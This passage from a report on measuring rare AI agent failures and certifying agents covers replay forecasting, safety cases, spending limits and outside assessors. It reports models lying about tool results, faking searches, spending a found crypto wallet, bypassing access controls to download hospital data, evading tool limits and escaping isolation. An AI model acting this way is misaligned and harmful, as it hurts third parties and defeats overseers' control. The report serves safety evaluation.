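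Out of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. The same 1,024 outputs also allow an importance-sampling estimate, so Reichherzer and colleagues could compare the two approaches. These are four of their results on longer coding tasks:

| Counted failure rate | Share of counted failures whose code also appeared in the amplified runs | Extrapolated rate ÷ counted rate | Importance-sampling rate ÷ counted rate |
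|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 in 10,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 3.9 in 1,000 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 7.2 in 1,000 | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

Importance sampling did better when the amplified model failed in the same ways as the trained one. When the two models failed in different ways, its estimate was off by a factor of 11 in one case and about 77 in another. A tester can't tell beforehand whether the two models will fail in the same ways, because finding the trained model's typical failures takes the large sample that the method is meant to avoid. Disagreement between the two estimates from the same runs is a useful warning. ALE has been tried only on Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

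### Measuring a model from the outside

Extrapolation can work from prompts and responses alone if the tester samples each request many times, but the other methods so far need token probabilities or other access to the model's internals. A company that rents its agent's model from a provider usually lacks that access, so it depends on the model's developer to apply those methods. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method called RareTrap that needs only prompts and responses.

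RareTrap reaches a rare event through a chain of more common ones. For example, the researchers estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium reasoning effort, would produce at least 6,000 tokens in response to a short prompt:

1. They sent 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 that produced the longest responses, which had at least 492 tokens.
2. They varied these prompts to get a new set of 1,000, all with responses at least that long. The longest tenth of these had at least 1,022 tokens.
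3. They repeated the process and reached 2,243 tokens.
4. In the last set, 23.3% of the responses reached 6,000 tokens.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300. It took 3,700 responses, because each new set reused 100 from the one before. In four comparisons with plain sampling on open-weight models, the average estimates fell within the sampling error, but Eshra and colleagues do not claim that the method is accurate for much rarer events.

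The method requires a failure that comes in degrees, such as a response that grows past 1,000 and 2,000 tokens on the way to 6,000. A payment to the wrong account has no obvious halfway point. The prompts were also unlike real requests, because the software built them by turning random numbers into tokens from a small model's vocabulary. Using a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as comparisons under controlled conditions rather than as rates to expect in use.

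### What changes when the model is an agent

With every method here, the failure rate depends on which requests the agent receives, and the tester has to assume what those will be. If real users send different requests, the estimate can be wrong even if the sampling was perfect. A fraudster is even harder to allow for, because he looks for the request most likely to elicit the failure and then repeats it.

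The grader's errors also limit how rare a failure anyone can measure. Importance sampling estimates how often the grader would label the original model's output a failure. If the grader wrongly labels 1 in 10,000 safe runs a failure, the estimate will average at least about 1 in 10,000, even if the true rate is 1 in a million. Angell and colleagues list mistakes by judge models among their method's limitations. For the office agent, a program that compares the paid account with the supplier record would be a much better grader than a language model.

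An agent's behavior also depends on chance events outside the model. Suppose an email search puts Harrow Paper's old account number first once in 10,000 searches, and the agent then uses that number one time in 100. The agent would make a wrong payment once in a million runs. Altering the model can raise only the second probability, so even a version that always used the old number when it came first would fail this way only once in 10,000 runs.

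The tester can avoid this problem by putting the old number first in every test run. If the agent then pays the wrong account in 1% of runs, and the search normally returns the old number first 1 time in 10,000, the overall failure rate is 1 in a million. About 10,000 test runs are enough to measure the 1% to within 10%. But the tester has to know how often the search really returns the old number first, and can't learn that from the model's probabilities. The tester also has to have thought of the search order as a possible cause.

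Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to longer conversations with a simulated user, whose replies would have to be as varied as those of real users. They have not tested this, and their experiments cover only single questions to models that don't write out their reasoning before answering.

Checking any of these methods on a realistic agent failure would require knowing the true rate from another source. Yang and colleagues identify the lack of cases with a known rate as a central obstacle. The company could start with a more common failure, such as one that happens once in 1,000 runs. About 100,000 ordinary runs would measure its rate to within 10%. If a rare-event method disagreed with that measurement, it would be hard to trust for a failure that happens once in a million runs.

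Success at 1 in 1,000 would still be limited evidence about much rarer failures, which may happen in different ways. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for a more ambitious approach that would estimate the chance of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes one. Such a method could cover failures that a search would probably miss.

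## Does testing on real usage predict behaviour after release?

A failure rate applies only to the kinds of request used to measure it. To predict behaviour after release, an evaluator has to know what people will ask the agent to do, or test it on a sample of what they already ask. OpenAI has tried the second approach with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, and its forecasts of how often new models would misbehave were usually fairly close. The evidence for agents is much more limited.

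### The operational profile

Software reliability engineers use the term operational profile for the distribution of tasks and situations that a system meets in real use. If p₁ is the share of tasks of the first kind and f₁ is the failure rate on them, and so on for the other kinds, then

overall failure rate = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + p₃f₃ + …

Suppose the office agent misdirects one payment in 20 when the supplier has recently changed banks and one in 10,000 otherwise. A company that makes 2,000 payments a month, 0.1% of them to suppliers that have recently changed banks, should expect 0.3 misdirected payments a month. A second company that uses the same agent and makes the same number of payments, but 2% of them to such suppliers, should expect 2.2, about seven times as many.

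Benchmark designers also usually choose the mix of tasks for reasons other than matching what users do. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that benchmarks cannot measure reliability when this mix differs from the users' own. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites a case in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Someone whose work is 80% like the first set and 20% like the second would see a failure rate of about 16%, compared with about 38% if the shares were reversed.

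*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates the profile of a system of agents from its usage log. The assessor sorts past tasks into groups of similar difficulty and counts them. When the log is short, the result depends on what the assessor believed beforehand, so the method uses a range of prior beliefs instead of one. In the standard version, if m of M logged tasks belong to a group and the prior counts as much as s extra tasks,

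share of the group = between m ÷ (M + s) and (m + s) ÷ (M + s)

If 2 of 200 logged payments went to suppliers that had changed banks, and s is 2, the share is between 1% and 2%, which means 1.2 to 2.2 wrong payments a month. This range doesn't include sampling error. A standard 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, so 200 payments are too few to tell the two companies above apart.

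### Weighting a benchmark by real requests

The weighting that Yu and colleagues propose applies the same idea to one kind of harmful request at a time:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real queries of that kind. Yu and colleagues took prevalence from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They took Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates from a benchmark.

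Two of the four results in their main table don't follow from the formula. For violence, the table gives a refusal rate of 80.6% and a prevalence of 0.79%, which produce 0.15%, but the printed result is 1.15%. For sexual content, 84.8% and 5.93% produce 0.90%, but the printed result is 0.12%. The paper's appendix shows what happened: the refusal rates and results of these two rows are swapped. These are the corrected figures:

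| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Calibrated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 query in 91,000 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 1 in 14,600 |
| Violence or extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1 in 830 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1 in 87 |

Sexual content is the most common failure, although an incorrect refusal rate in the printed table makes violence look more common. With the correct rate, one query in 87 is an unrefused request for sexual content, rather than one in 110. These requests are about 1,000 times as common as unrefused requests for self-harm, rather than 800 times.

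Weighting corrects how much each kind of request counts, but the requests within each kind may still differ from real ones. The benchmark's requests about violence, for example, may be easier or harder to refuse than the ones real users send. WildChat's users agreed to publish their conversations in return for free access, so they may not be typical. Yu and colleagues claim only that even rough estimates of how common each kind of request is can change how a benchmark result looks.

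They also include severity when they estimate what copyright violations might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users. They multiply the number of queries by the chances of a jailbreak, a failure and a legal claim, and then by a typical damages award of about $32,000, which gives roughly $10,000 a year. But the awards in their data mostly lie between $345 and $2.9 million, so the estimate could be anywhere from about $100 to $1 million a year.

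### Replaying conversations with a new model

A developer with access to real conversations can skip the benchmark. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI does this:

1. Sample recent conversations at random. Cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and remove information that identifies the user.
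2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour, and add any that matter to the list of known kinds.
4. Have a grading model count each kind. Its share of the replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

The test covered four models, using about 200,000 conversations each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026 and came only from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about what a tool returned.

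### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Since the same graders produced both the forecasts and the later measurements, this figure shows how well the method predicts the graders' verdicts. If the graders miss half of all lies about tools both before and after release, the forecast still looks accurate.

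Forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the strictest test, because Williams and colleagues pre-registered them. These are some of the best and worst, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
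| Stating facts it believes to be false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted that lying about tools would triple, which no one could have learned from GPT-5.2's record. But the last forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and assuming no change would have been better for the last two rows.

Overall, the forecasts did not beat that assumption. They were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but their average score was slightly worse. They did better on the kinds that matter most, those whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where they were closer for 8 out of 11.

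Williams and colleagues also compared replay with OpenAI's existing test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, replay correctly predicted whether a kind of forbidden content would become more or less common in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for the older test. Among the 13 cases with large changes, replay was right in 12 and the older test in 7, but a developer can't know before release which cases these will be.

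The pre-registration was less strict than it sounds. The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the software and filed new ones on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone looked at the outcomes. It later corrected two errors in the comparison figures that had favoured replay. Replay still beat the older test on exact rates (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation, because they had already seen the outcomes when they made the corrections.

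To find the source of the large errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The rates should have matched the real ones, but some were far off, so the replay software must have differed from the real product. Without that difference, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The test set-up therefore mattered more than differences between the old and new conversations, and it is easier to fix. OpenAI has since changed the software.

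### Rare behaviour, new behaviour and test awareness

OpenAI says the lowest rate the method can measure is about one case in 200,000 messages. A sample of 200,000 replies would contain one such case on average, but 37% of the time it would contain none. A behaviour that never appeared in the replay could therefore occur 500 times a day in a product that handles 100 million messages a day.

Detecting a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has listed takes more cases. Williams and colleagues searched GPT-5.4's real conversations and found no new kind, which they take as evidence that none occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000. This assumes that the search always finds a kind that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The main evidence for that assumption is that the search, run afterwards on a replay of GPT-5.1, found the calculator trick, the only new kind they know of in these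 releases. That trick was fairly common, so the result doesn't show that the search would find a rarer or better hidden kind.

Replay seems to make models less likely to recognise tests. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. GPT-5.2 was also replaying its own conversations, whereas a new model has to continue from an older model's replies and might notice that it didn't write them.

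### A version for outsiders

Only the developer has the private conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method with 100,000 public conversations from WildChat. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is a good result for conversations two to three years old. The WildChat version correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons.

Testing on public chat data was much worse at predicting the failures that matter most for agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) picked out six kinds of misbehaviour that seem most connected with agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The prediction errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled had at most two user messages. An outsider who wants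 to forecast an agent's failures would need records of agents at work.

### Replaying an agent's work

A chatbot's next reply needs only the conversation so far, but an agent's next step also depends on what its tools return. If the new version of the office agent searches for an email the old version never looked for, the record contains no result to give it. Letting the new version use the real mailbox and bank account would risk causing the harm the test is meant to predict.

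Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the tool results. They replayed about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to agents running on GPT-5.4, this time with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The simulating model had four aids:

- the record of the original run, so that it could repeat real results, including temporary faults
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could execute commands
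- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

As a test of how realistic the results were, a GPT-5.4 judge saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A judge may have to guess which results are simulated because the simulation is good or because the judge is poor. Williams and colleagues reduced the second risk by alternately improving the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. A realistic result can still be false. An invented supplier record with a believable account number would pass this test, but it would not help test whether the agent pays the right account.

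A second check deals with this better. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks with simulated tools, it misbehaved at about the same rates as in the real runs. The replay also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper doesn't compare that prediction with GPT-5.5's later behaviour. The accuracy figures for released models therefore all come from ChatGPT.

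For the office agent, the company could restore a copy of the mailbox and supplier records from the day of each past payment and add a payment tool that moves no money. The new version of the agent could then search the copy for anything and get the results it would have got that day.

### What replay leaves out

Past requests show what people wanted from the old model. A bookkeeper who asked it to pay single invoices may ask a better model to close the month's accounts instead. If the new model can also create supplier records, no old request will test that, because nobody could have asked for it.

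Attackers are a harder problem, because a replay tests the new agent only on fraudulent emails already in the mailbox, and fraudsters will adapt their future emails to the new version.

On long tasks, a new agent soon diverges from the recorded run. If it makes the same tool call as the old agent 90% of the time at each step, it has a 43% chance of matching the recording for eight steps and almost no chance of matching it for 100. OpenAI's method for ChatGPT replays only one reply. Replaying several did not improve the forecasts in early experiments, but that may not hold for agents, whose mistakes can build on one another.

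The method is also likely to miss rare disasters, because they happen less often than the lowest rate it can measure. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, as rare-event methods do, but this can't help with a danger that never appears in the old conversations.

### Release as a measurement

A developer can measure some of what replay leaves out by releasing the agent in stages. Suppose the office agent makes 200,000 payments for 100 companies in a month, and none are wrong. By the rule of three, its failure rate is below about 1 in 67,000. At that rate, it could still make up to 300 wrong payments a month across 10,000 such companies. The first stage therefore doesn't show that full release is safe, but it would have exposed a much worse agent while only 100 companies were using it.

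The bound assumes that the first companies are typical and that somebody notices every failure. Early customers may be unusually careful or have simpler accounts. A supplier may take two months to complain about an unpaid invoice, and by then every company may be using the agent.

Developers use automated monitors to find failures sooner. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. But a completion is a single output, and an agent may produce hundreds in one task, so the share of tasks affected could be much higher.

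A monitor can also miss failures. According to AINews, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents flagged every conversation that employees had independently reported, as well as others they had not. This is encouraging, but employees mostly report failures that are easy to notice, and those may also be easier for the monitor to detect.

### The incidents of 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing cases of misbehaviour by its models under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and by 16 October it had published 19. In one, a model under test found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet online and made a payment from it without permission, reasoning that the owner had "effectively abandoned" the funds. In another, a model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. The model that graded this work did not consistently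 mark it as wrong.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. OpenAI found the 26 June wallet payment in September.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of incident:

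- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool that fetches web pages

Anthropic found little real-world harm. In a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases described in detail arose in ordinary work such as searching the web and filling in forms. Anthropic thinks clearer limits in the test tasks might have prevented some of them, but adds that people give agents unclear tasks every day.

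These cases show that earlier testing had not removed such behaviour before the agents got access to real websites. They don't show how often released products fail, because most of the agents were being tested or used inside the companies. The cases also support the decision to simulate tools, since several of the tests caused the kind of harm that tests are meant to predict. Both companies have since cut off live internet access in their internal evaluations.

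### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

The number of published incidents depends on much more than how often agents misbehave:

published incidents = runs × failure rate × share detected × share published

Suppose a company with 100 million runs detects 10% of failures and publishes half of those. Nineteen published cases would then mean 380 failures, or about 1 in 260,000 runs. If it instead has a billion runs, detects half of the failures and publishes all of those, the same 19 cases would mean 38 failures, or about 1 in 26 million runs.

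The number of incidents a company finds depends partly on how hard it looks. OpenAI says that it has extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation runs, so it may now publish more cases even if its models improve. Companies also differ in how much they publish. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases described in enough detail to assess, includes 24 from public sources, 21 of which came from Anthropic's own reports on its models. Anthropic's agents may be no worse than others, since a company that publishes nothing would not appear.

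Even when the number of runs is known, the result depends on which runs are counted. The table uses three counts that Anthropic published about incidents in hacking tests.

| What happened | Out of | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 runs with unauthorised actions | 43 runs of one UK government test | 21% |
| 6 runs in which Claude broke into real systems | 141,006 runs that might have had internet access | 1 in 23,500 |
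| 4 incidents of the same kind, one of them found later | 481 million records of many kinds | 1 in 120 million |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It is a real rate, but only for one model, Claude Mythos 5, on one hacking exercise with internet access on and some safeguards off. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that the six runs in the second row made up three incidents.

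Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains the third row. The first search missed a set of records that contained a fourth incident, so Anthropic searched far more widely and found nothing else as serious. The wider search is good evidence that few such incidents remain undiscovered, but most of the 481 million records it covered probably offered no chance to break into anything. All four incidents also came from tests that one outside partner had set up wrongly, so they are closer to one observation than to four.

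To estimate how often the office agent fails, the company also has to check runs that raised no alarm. Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 200,000 runs, and people confirm 30 failures among them. They then check 3,000 of the other runs at random and find none. By the rule of three, up to 1 in 1,000 of the unflagged runs could still be failures, so the total could be anywhere from 30 to about 230. A program can catch wrong account numbers without sampling, by comparing every payment with the supplier record. But some failures take judgement to recognise, such as opening a colleague's salary file without a good reason, and only the random check in this monitoring puts an upper limit on how many of those the alarms missed.

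## What could a safety certificate for an agent truthfully say?

Testing, red-teaming and monitoring give a company several results about its agent. A certificate has to combine them into a claim that a buyer or insurer can rely on. Other industries have issued such certificates for decades, and those certificates usually cover less than buyers assume.

### Certificates in other industries

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. The manufacturer first writes a document called a security target. This document identifies the product's version and configuration, lists the threats the product should resist, and states assumptions about its surroundings, such as that administrators are trustworthy. A licensed laboratory then checks the product against the security target. If the manufacturer changes the product,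 the certificate doesn't automatically cover the new version.

Many of these certificates include an assurance level from 1 to 7, which describes how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how secure the product is. Windows 2000 received level 4 in 2002, yet attackers kept finding vulnerabilities in it. The certificate was still correct, because the evaluation assumed well-managed users who would make only casual attempts to break in. Those assumptions did not hold for a company that connected the system to the internet.

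Safety integrity levels come from IEC 61508, a standard for electronic systems that prevent physical accidents, such as a chemical plant's emergency shutdown system. Yu and colleagues note that these levels turn an acceptable risk into a target probability of dangerous failure. For a system in continuous use, level 1 allows less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and level 4 allows less than one in 100 million hours.

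The standard gives a sense of scale, though it isn't meant for invoices. The office agent would make about 274,000 payments in 100,000 hours, or 11.4 years. The company would need about 820,000 clean runs, by the zero-failure formula, to show that the agent met even the lowest level.

Under IEC 61508, a manufacturer can't rely on a failure rate alone. The standard treats software faults as design errors rather than random failures like those of worn-out parts. For each safety integrity level, it recommends methods of design, review and testing, and the manufacturer has to keep records showing that it used suitable ones.

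An agent's benchmark score usually comes with no list of threats, no target failure rate and no evidence about how the developer built the agent. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report a single figure without a confidence interval. Of the 36 benchmarks that distinguish levels of harm, only 14 give a principled reason for the levels. Some of this is easy to add, but evidence about design is harder to provide because reviewers can't read a model's weights the way they can read the harness's code.

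### A safety case for the invoice agent

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The writer starts with the overall claim and divides it into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that somebody can check.

Suppose the company wants to claim that, in the tested configuration, the agent's ordinary mistakes will cost less than $240,000 a year on average, and that the agent can never pay out more than $250,000 in a day. Payments normally total about $200,000 a day.

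| Smaller claim | Evidence | Kind of evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can pay only accounts in the supplier record, up to $10,000 at a time and $250,000 a day | Review of the payment tool's code and permissions | Limit built into the system | A bug in the code, or a false entry in the record |
| Faults that the company has repaired have not returned | The agent passes all 200 tasks, including the Harrow Paper case, several times each | Benchmark | A grader that misses the fault |
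| The agent makes a mistake on fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary payments | No mistakes on 3,000 different past invoices | Statistical bound, 95% confidence | New invoices unlike the old ones, or mistakes that come in clusters |
| A fraudster who can only send email will find it hard to get paid | Two experts tried for 200 hours in total and failed | Red-teaming | A better idea, or cheaper attack tools |

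The $240,000 is 24,000 payments a year times 1 in 1,000 times the $10,000 limit. The real cost should be lower, because most payments are smaller and an honest supplier will usually return a duplicate. This calculation doesn't use the benchmark, but the benchmark covers rare cases that may hardly appear among 3,000 past invoices, such as a supplier that has just changed banks.

Setting the argument out this way also shows what each piece of evidence supports. If new invoices differ from the 3,000 tested ones, the $240,000 figure may be wrong. If the red team overlooked an attack, fraud could cause losses that the figure doesn't include. The daily ceiling holds in both cases because it depends only on the payment tool.

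When a claim depends on every step of an argument, high confidence in the claim requires extremely high confidence in each step, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. If the four steps were independent and the company were 95% sure of each, it would be only about 81% sure of all four. To be 95% sure of all four, it would need to be almost 99% sure of each.

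People can also write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe given its long service record. A company that already likes its agent could make the same mistake, so someone with no stake in the release should try to refute each step of the safety case.

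### Limits that hold on every chain

The limit on payments supports a stronger claim than any of the behavioural tests. Let p(c) be the probability of an execution chain c on a given day and h(c) the money that the agent pays out wrongly on it. Then

expected loss = the sum of p(c) × h(c) over all chains

Tests provide information about the probability p(c), mostly for chains like the ones tested. A daily limit B guarantees that the loss h(c) is at most B for every chain. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the expected loss can't exceed B, whatever the probabilities are. This holds even if a fraudster chooses the chain, the model behaves differently outside tests, or the provider replaces the model.

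Making actions reversible also reduces h(c). Suppose each payment waits 24 hours before it leaves the bank, and the bookkeeper cancels nine out of ten wrong ones. The loss falls by about 90% if the wrong payments the bookkeeper misses are of typical size. Unlike the daily limit, this 90% is an estimate, because it depends on how carefully the bookkeeper works.

A daily limit also allows a much larger loss if nobody notices the problem:

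maximum loss = daily limit × working days before someone notices

If the company compares its invoices with the bank's records every day, the maximum is $250,000. If it waits two months (42 working days) for a supplier to complain, the maximum is about $10.5 million.

Limits make an agent less useful. An agent paying $300,000 of quarter-end invoices would stop halfway until a person raised the limit, and someone would have to handle every payment above $10,000. Adding Progent, the defence that checks tool calls against a policy, cut the number of office tasks an agent completed by about half.

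People loosen an agent's limits when those limits get in the way. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed practically any command.

Asking a person to approve each action is a weak limit for a similar reason. Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, since they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. So the company would probably do better to have the bookkeeper review one daily list of large payments than to interrupt her for each one.

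Some rules that look like built-in limits depend on a model's judgement. Claude Code's auto mode, which checks permissions automatically, uses a classifier that "is designed to never approve" a category of actions that includes sending secrets outside the company. The classifier can misjudge an action, so a certificate should list this rule and its measured error rate with the behavioural evidence.

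Ordinary technical limits can fail too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that, during internal security tests, models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. A limit also covers only the harm it was designed for, so a cap on spending won't stop an agent from emailing the payroll to the wrong person.

### What the certificate should contain

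For the office agent, an honest certificate might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, and the date of the provider's last change |
| Harness | Release number, standing instructions and memory settings |
| Tools and limits | Reads email, invoices and supplier records; pays only recorded accounts, up to $10,000 each and $250,000 a day |
| Tested distribution | Invoices drawn at random from the past year, each with a copy of that day's mailbox |
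| Runs | 3,000, one per invoice, with no wrong payments |
| Upper bound | 0.1% of payments drawn in the same way, at 95% confidence |
| Attack effort | Two experts, 200 hours in total, with their own copy of the product and the ability to email the agent; no success |
| Known gaps | Foreign currencies, dishonest employees, leaks of confidential data |
| Changes that void it | Any change to the entries for model, harness, tools or limits; use for other work; a new kind of failure; the passing of six months |

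The list of changes is long because an agent can change without its owner doing anything. Zhou (2026) notes in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that even an updated collection of documents can alter a product's behaviour. In regulated fields such as healthcare, a large enough change in behaviour may require a new assessment or a notice to the regulator.

If a provider updates its model every few weeks, a certificate that lapses with each update may be of little use. Under Common Criteria, a manufacturer can keep its certificate after a small change if its analysis shows that security is unaffected. This is harder for agents, because nobody can reliably predict which changes to a model or harness will matter. The provider could instead divide the certificate into one part covering the test results and another covering the spending limit. A new model would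 invalidate only the first part, so the second could stay in force while the provider repeats the tests.

Anthropic's report on the auto mode tests already contains several of these entries. It names the exact releases of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, gives the number of scenarios and attempts, and lists the safeguards the testers left out. It also notes that OpenAI had released a new version of its automatic reviewer a week earlier, which could change the results. But it doesn't give an upper limit on the attacks' success rate, though readers can calculate one from the 720 failed attacks. It also doesn't say how much work went into designing the attacks, and readers have no way to work that out.

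### Standards, law and outside assessors

In the United States, NIST advises evaluators on how to run benchmarks and report the results. Its guidance is voluntary and sets no maximum failure rate for agents.

The EU AI Act goes further for the most powerful general-purpose models, whose developers must evaluate them, test them against attacks, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice names four systemic risks, which Murray and colleagues list as cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These duties apply to the model, but the safety of an office agent also depends on its harness and tools. For uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include screening job applicants but not paying invoices, it provides for an assessment of the whole system and a new one after any substantial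 modification.

OpenAI wants developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any large reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it calls safety cases an aspiration and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour.

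Outside assessors have started to examine such claims from inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risks from agents they use internally. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. According to a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't block the team's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

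METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Readers can check only part of the reasoning. In a related report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

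OpenAI made agreements with four assessors in November, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the plan in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will assess:

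1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These could be the steps of a safety case, with outsiders checking the evidence for each. However, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

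Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the lab takes no payment from OpenAI, can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI, and doesn't consider its access comparable to an employee's. The lab will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from an association of evaluators.

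In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was too narrow and didn't include OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also says there are no standards for what assessors should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them.

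The company with the office agent can use these reports as evidence about the model, but it still has to test its own harness, tools and invoices.

### Can one number sum up the risk?

Murray and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, think developers can estimate risk in units such as dollars a year. Their method for misuse has six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method.
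2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these quantities without AI.
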